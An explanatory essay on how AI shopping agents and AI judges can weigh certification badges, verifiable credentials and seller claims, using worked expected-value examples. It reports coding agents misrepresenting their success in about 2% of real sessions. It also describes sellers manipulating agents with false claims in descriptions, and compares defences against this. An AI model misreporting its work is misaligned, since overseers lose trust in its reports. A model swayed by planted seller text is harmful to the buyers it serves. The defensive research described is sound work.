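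*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI removes identifying details from recent real conversations, keeps the opening part of each and has a new model continue from there. This makes the test more like real use, but it cannot cover requests that people will make only once the new model is available.

Monitoring an AI system in use avoids the problem of making tests realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. OpenAI paused the internal use of one model after incidents and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving performance on those tests also made behaviour safer in practice.

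Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, and it can miss rare failures. If a serious failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a sample of 8,600 has only about an 8% chance of including one. A monitor that reads records of an agent's work may also overlook harm that appears later or elsewhere, such as when a customer acts on a plausible but wrong answer. Users' conversations are private, and OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally cannot see them. Independent certifiers therefore often lack the best evidence of how a model behaves in use, which stays with the company that wants the badge.

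## How an automated evaluator should weigh a badge

An AI agent or AI judge almost never has a measured likelihood ratio for a badge. It can still work out whether the badge deserves any weight, and sometimes it can check the seller directly instead. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and a bad result on any of the first three is enough reason to ignore the badge.

1. Confirm with the certifier's own register that the badge is genuine and current. The agent should find the register itself, because a dishonest shop can link its seal to a fake one.
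2. Extract the exact claim, the system and version it covers, and its dates.
3. Ask whether the claim bears on the decision.
4. Find out how many applicants the certifier refuses, how many badges it has revoked, who pays it and whether it is accredited.
5. Look for a comparison of holders and non-holders on an outcome that the certifier does not control.
6. Test the seller or product directly if that is cheap.
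7. Act in proportion to the stakes.

Only the fifth step measures the likelihood ratio, but the certifier's refusal rate can put an upper limit on how much its check contributes to that ratio. Suppose 20% of applicants are bad and the certifier refuses 2% of all applicants. Even if every refusal is correct, the certifier passes 90% of the bad applicants, so its check can multiply the ratio by at most 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. If 20% of applicants are bad, TRUSTe's refusal rate of 12% gives a limit of 2.5. These limits are too low if many bad applicants withdraw or improve before the certifier decides.

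An agent may need explicit instructions to consider incentives. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets in which GPT-5.1 agents played both experts and customers. Each expert diagnosed a customer's problem and chose between a treatment that cost the expert 2 and one that cost 6. In one version, customers could verify which treatment they had received. An expert who charged 3 and 7 would earn the same from both and have no reason to choose the wrong one, whereas an expert who charged 3 and 9 would earn more from the expensive treatment. The customers focused on low prices and ignored these margins, and over repeated rounds verification worked no better than having no rules. Making experts liable for solving the problem did work, even in a single round.

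### When a direct check pays

Suppose the refurbished laptop costs $400 at the unfamiliar shop with the seal and $460 at a retailer the buyer already trusts. A good shop saves the buyer $60. A bad one takes the $400 and delivers nothing, and the buyer then has to go to the retailer after all. If b is the chance that the shop is bad, the expected gain from buying there instead of at the retailer is:

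60 × (1 − b) − 400 × b

This is positive only if b is below 13%. The agent could also spend $15 on a check that passes 90% of good shops and 10% of bad ones, and buy from the shop only if it passes. The expected gain is then:

0.9 × 60 × (1 − b) − 0.1 × 400 × b − 15

As before, 80% of shops are good. The table shows what the agent should do for three possible values of the seal's likelihood ratio.

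| Likelihood ratio | Chance that the shop is bad | Gain from buying unchecked | Gain from checking first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | $38 | $35 | Buy unchecked |
| 1 | 20% | −$32 | $20 | Check |
| 0.5 | 33% | −$93 | $8 | Check |

The check is worth most, about $42 before its fee, when the shop has close to a 13% chance of being bad and the agent could reasonably choose either option. It is worth much less when the badge leaves little doubt about the shop.

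An agent that does not know the ratio might consider all three values equally likely after seeing the seal. The shop then has a 19% chance of being bad, so the agent should check it, for an expected gain of $20.80. Learning the ratio first would raise the expected gain by only $1.19. If the $15 check were unavailable, learning the ratio would be worth $12.70. Research into a badge is therefore most useful when the seller is hard to test, although an agent can also reuse the result for every other shop with the same seal.

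On an $8 phone case with the same proportions, the check would be worth at most 70 cents for any of the three ratios, so the agent should not pay $15 for it. In *Paying to Know*, Ventirozos and Shardlow (2026) propose a similar rule for agents that buy product information in small pieces: stop when the next piece is worth less than it costs. In their example, an agent looking for a used car under £9,000 pays £0.25 for a summary of the service history, £1.50 for detailed records and, if the car still looks promising, a £20 deposit towards an independent inspection. For a replacement engine belt that costs £15 to £35, the agent spends a few pence on information. The prices are illustrative, and Ventirozos and Shardlow have not tested the market. They also leave aside the serious problem that sellers may not offer the records that would put a buyer off.

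Reducing the stakes can work better than gathering evidence. If an escrow service held the payment until the laptop arrived, a bad shop might cost the buyer only $40 in delays. Buying without checking would then have an expected gain of $27 even with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so the agent would have little need to evaluate the seal.

### Counting only what the badge adds

The ratio of 5 applies to an agent that knows nothing else about the shop. An agent that already has other information, K, needs a different ratio:

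P(badge | good, K) / P(badge | bad, K)

The two can differ greatly. Suppose that only established shops get the seal, and that most established shops are good:

| | Good shops | Good shops with the seal | Bad shops | Bad shops with the seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 500 | 400 | 25 | 20 |
| New | 300 | 0 | 175 | 0 |
| All | 800 | 400 | 200 | 20 |

Across all 1,000 shops, 50% of good ones and 10% of bad ones have the seal, which gives the ratio of 5. Among established shops, 80% of both groups have it, so the ratio is 1. An agent that knows the shop is established should put the odds that it is good at 500 to 25, or 20 to 1, and should not change them because of the seal. If it multiplied those odds by 5, it would put the chance that the shop is bad at 1% instead of 4.8%.

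The same applies to an AI judge that has read a paper. The author's university may predict quality fairly well before the judge reads anything, but afterwards the judge should count the university's name only for what it indicates about quality beyond what the text already shows.

A second badge also needs a ratio that takes the first into account:

ratio for both badges = ratio for the first × ratio for the second among holders of the first

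Suppose a certifier inspects a shop once and then issues both a security seal and a privacy seal to every shop that passes. Alone, each seal has a likelihood ratio of 5. An agent that multiplied the two would get 25 and put the chance that the shop is good at 99%. But every holder of the first seal also has the second, so the second has a ratio of 1 once the first is counted, and the correct figure is still 95%. If the privacy seal required an extra test that 90% of the good holders and 60% of the bad ones passed, its ratio would be 1.5 instead.

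Badges with different names can depend on the same work. LiteLLM obtained both its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 badges through Delve, so a fault in Delve's process could have affected both. AI shoppers may not give less weight to badges that overlap in this way. When Buecheler and colleagues combined an endorsement, a popularity claim and a scarcity message, they detected no reduction in the effect of each on GPT-4o. However, those claims did not share a source, so giving each one full weight was not necessarily a mistake.

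### What signed credentials can prove

Signed digital credentials can automate most of the first two steps. One format is the verifiable credential from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026) describes three main roles. An issuer signs a set of claims, a holder keeps them and presents them on request, and a verifier checks them. For the laptop seal, these would be the certifier, the shop and the buyer's agent. The credential can carry start and end dates, and the issuer can publish a list showing which credentials it has suspended or revoked.

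Accepting only signed credentials makes a large difference if forgery is the problem. Suppose 50% of good shops and 10% of bad ones have earned a seal, and another 30% of bad shops copy its image. Good shops are then only 1.25 times as likely as bad ones to display the seal (50% versus 40%). Once agents accept only signed credentials, that ratio returns to 5. But if 20% of good shops and 40% of bad ones have genuine seals, requiring signatures leaves the ratio at 0.5.

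The W3C standard *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes verification from validation. Verification establishes that a credential is authentic and current, but not that its claims are true. In validation, the verifier decides whether the claims are good enough for its purpose, and the standard leaves the methods to the verifier.

For example, ControlScan gave its "Registered Member" seal to sites with severe vulnerabilities, and a signed version of the seal would have passed every check of authenticity. An end date would have made TRUSTe's seals lapse unless it renewed them, but TRUSTe could have renewed them without a review. A signature on TRUSTe's faulty member list would have proved only that the list, including its mistake, came from TRUSTe.

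A newer W3C draft, *Recognized Entities v1.0* (Jeyakumar, Chadwick and colleagues, 2026), would let software check the certifier's accreditation too. One of its examples is a safety certificate for an imported product. If the software does not recognise the laboratory that issued the certificate, it looks for a signed list that names the laboratory and checks who issued the list. It repeats this for each issuer until it reaches a body it already trusts, such as a national accreditation authority, or a limit on the number of steps.

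The draft's threat model includes forged credentials, impostors, out-of-date lists and list publishers that shut out competitors, but not a recognised certifier that passes applicants who should fail. The September 2026 version is labelled experimental and unfit for production use. In November, the working group expected to move the draft to the next stage of standardisation by early December, according to W3C's *WG New Spec*.

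Signed identities could also make it harder for sellers to escape their records. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) argues that reputation has less effect when a seller can easily replace its identity. Its model predicts that attested information matters most when the seller knows much more than the buyer, for example about how a shop handles personal data.

### Tests of defences

An agent that verifies a signature may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had agents choose between two software packages. One package's description made a false claim, for example that developers had stopped work on the other package and that this one was its successor. The publisher made the claim under its own name and gave the agent no instructions. In one test, the claim misled the agent in all 72 cases. With a valid signature attached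 to the package, the claim still misled the agent in 69 of the 72 cases, and in half of the replies the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

They then tested several defences with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. To measure side effects, they also applied each defence to 353 honest pairs of listings, or the relevant part of them, and counted how often the agent's choice changed.

| Defence | Cases in which the false claim still worked | Honest choices changed |
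|---|---|---|
| Label each description as its publisher's statement | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Add a warning that nobody has checked the descriptions | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Mark the suspect sentence as unverified and not to be used | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Delete the suspect sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| Delete the whole description | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

Labels failed because the model attributed the claim to the publisher and then treated it as fact anyway. Even the strongest label sometimes backfired, because the model misread the note about the claim as an official warning about the honest package. Deleting the sentence that contained the claim avoided this.

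The final method first checks whether a description makes a claim about a competitor, which publishers have no authority to do, and deletes a sentence only if it does. Nobody has to find out whether the claim is true. The combined method stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded against two models and changed none of 348 honest choices. The extra model call added about 13% to the cost of a decision.

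False badges would get through this filter because it lets publishers say anything about their own products. A filter for badges would also need a rule that only the certifier can state that a product is certified. The agent's software could then delete "certified secure" from the seller's text and fill a separate certification field from the certifier's register. Wang proposed similar fields for tool registries but did not test whether anyone could keep them accurate.

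Telling an evaluator to be sceptical is less dependable. With the warning in the table, seven in ten false claims still worked. Wang's instruction affected only one model, and Brown and colleagues' instruction made an AI judge ignore more true expert notes as well as more false ones.

Access to the full evidence is not enough by itself, because the Claude judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment often found the right answer and then deferred to a false note. A developer could reduce this risk by having the model record its own estimate without seeing the badge. Ordinary software could then adjust that estimate using the badge's likelihood ratio.

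### The case for ignoring badges

A simpler policy is to remove every badge and endorsement before the agent chooses, so that sellers can't use them to manipulate it. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that popularity claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced every tested AI recommender's accuracy on shopping tasks, by 18.5% to 24.5%. The policy would also end the contest in which two sellers both pay for a badge and neither gains.

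The laptop example shows when this policy costs little. An agent that ignores the seal assumes the shop has the usual 20% chance of being bad. It therefore pays for the $15 check if it can, and otherwise goes to the retailer. The table compares its expected gains with those of an agent that always trusts the seal and buys.

| True likelihood ratio | Trust the seal | Ignore it and check | Ignore it with no check available |
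|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $38 | $35 | $0 |
| 1 | −$32 | $20 | $0 |
| 0.5 | −$93 | $8 | $0 |

If the agent can check the claim, ignoring an informative seal costs less than $4, while trusting a misleading one costs about $101. Blind trust would then be better only if informative seals were at least 28 times as common as those with a ratio of 0.5. If the agent can't check, ignoring an informative seal costs $38. An agent therefore has a strong reason to ignore badges for claims it can test, such as a laptop's specifications, and a much weaker one for claims about a shop's internal security.

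Much of the harm from ignoring the seal would fall on good sellers that nobody has heard of. When no check is available, an agent that ignores the seal always buys from the familiar retailer, so none of the 800 good shops makes a sale. If the agent used a seal with a ratio of 5, 400 of them would have a chance. Markets run by AI agents may already favour a few sellers. Erlei and Meub found that sales in their simulations were much more concentrated than in comparable experiments with people.

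Ignoring badges would also weaken the reason to earn them. If no agent took a security seal into account, a shop would gain nothing from having it, and some shops would not make the security improvements needed to pass the inspection. Similarly, some eBay sellers might not have shipped on time if the badge had not depended on it.

A reasonable compromise is to delete claims that sellers can write for free and to give a verified badge a ratio of 1 until evidence supports a different figure. Certifiers whose badges are informative would then have a reason to publish how holders and non-holders perform. But even a careful new certifier has no such record, so a buyer who cannot check the seller may want to give some credit to a certifier that publishes its tests and lets outsiders repeat them.

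### Full reports and shared errors

Agents have an advantage over busy human buyers because they can read the report behind a badge every time. A SOC 2 report may show that the audit ended ten months ago, left out the payment system or found that former employees still had access. Any of these facts could change the decision, and the badge shows none of them. However, sellers often release such reports only under confidentiality terms, and a fabricated report can be as detailed as a real one. The agent should treat the report as evidence and ignore any instructions in it, since the seller may have supplied the file.

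The corresponding weakness is that many agents may be copies of one model. Suppose a misleading badge fools 10% of buyers. If 1,000 people judge it independently, it fools about 100 of them. If 1,000 agents share the same weakness, there may be a 90% chance that it fools none of them and a 10% chance that it fools them all. The average number fooled is the same only if sellers don't test their badges first. A seller with its own copy of the model can try different wordings until one works, then use it on every buyer.

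Asking the same model several times gives little protection. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but three copies with the same weakness are still wrong 10% of the time. Using different models can help. In Louck and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 never tried to install the falsely promoted package, while Claude Opus 5 tried in 60% of cases. But Khan and colleagues found that larger models mostly preferred the same sources, so models from different developers may still share some mistakes.

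A company whose agents make thousands of purchases can also measure a badge's likelihood ratio by recording which sellers fail to deliver. If the seal had a ratio of 0.5, 33% of the shops with it and 16% of those without it would be bad. About 90 purchases from different shops in each group would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This works only for harm that buyers notice and report, so it would reveal undelivered laptops much sooner than misused personal data.
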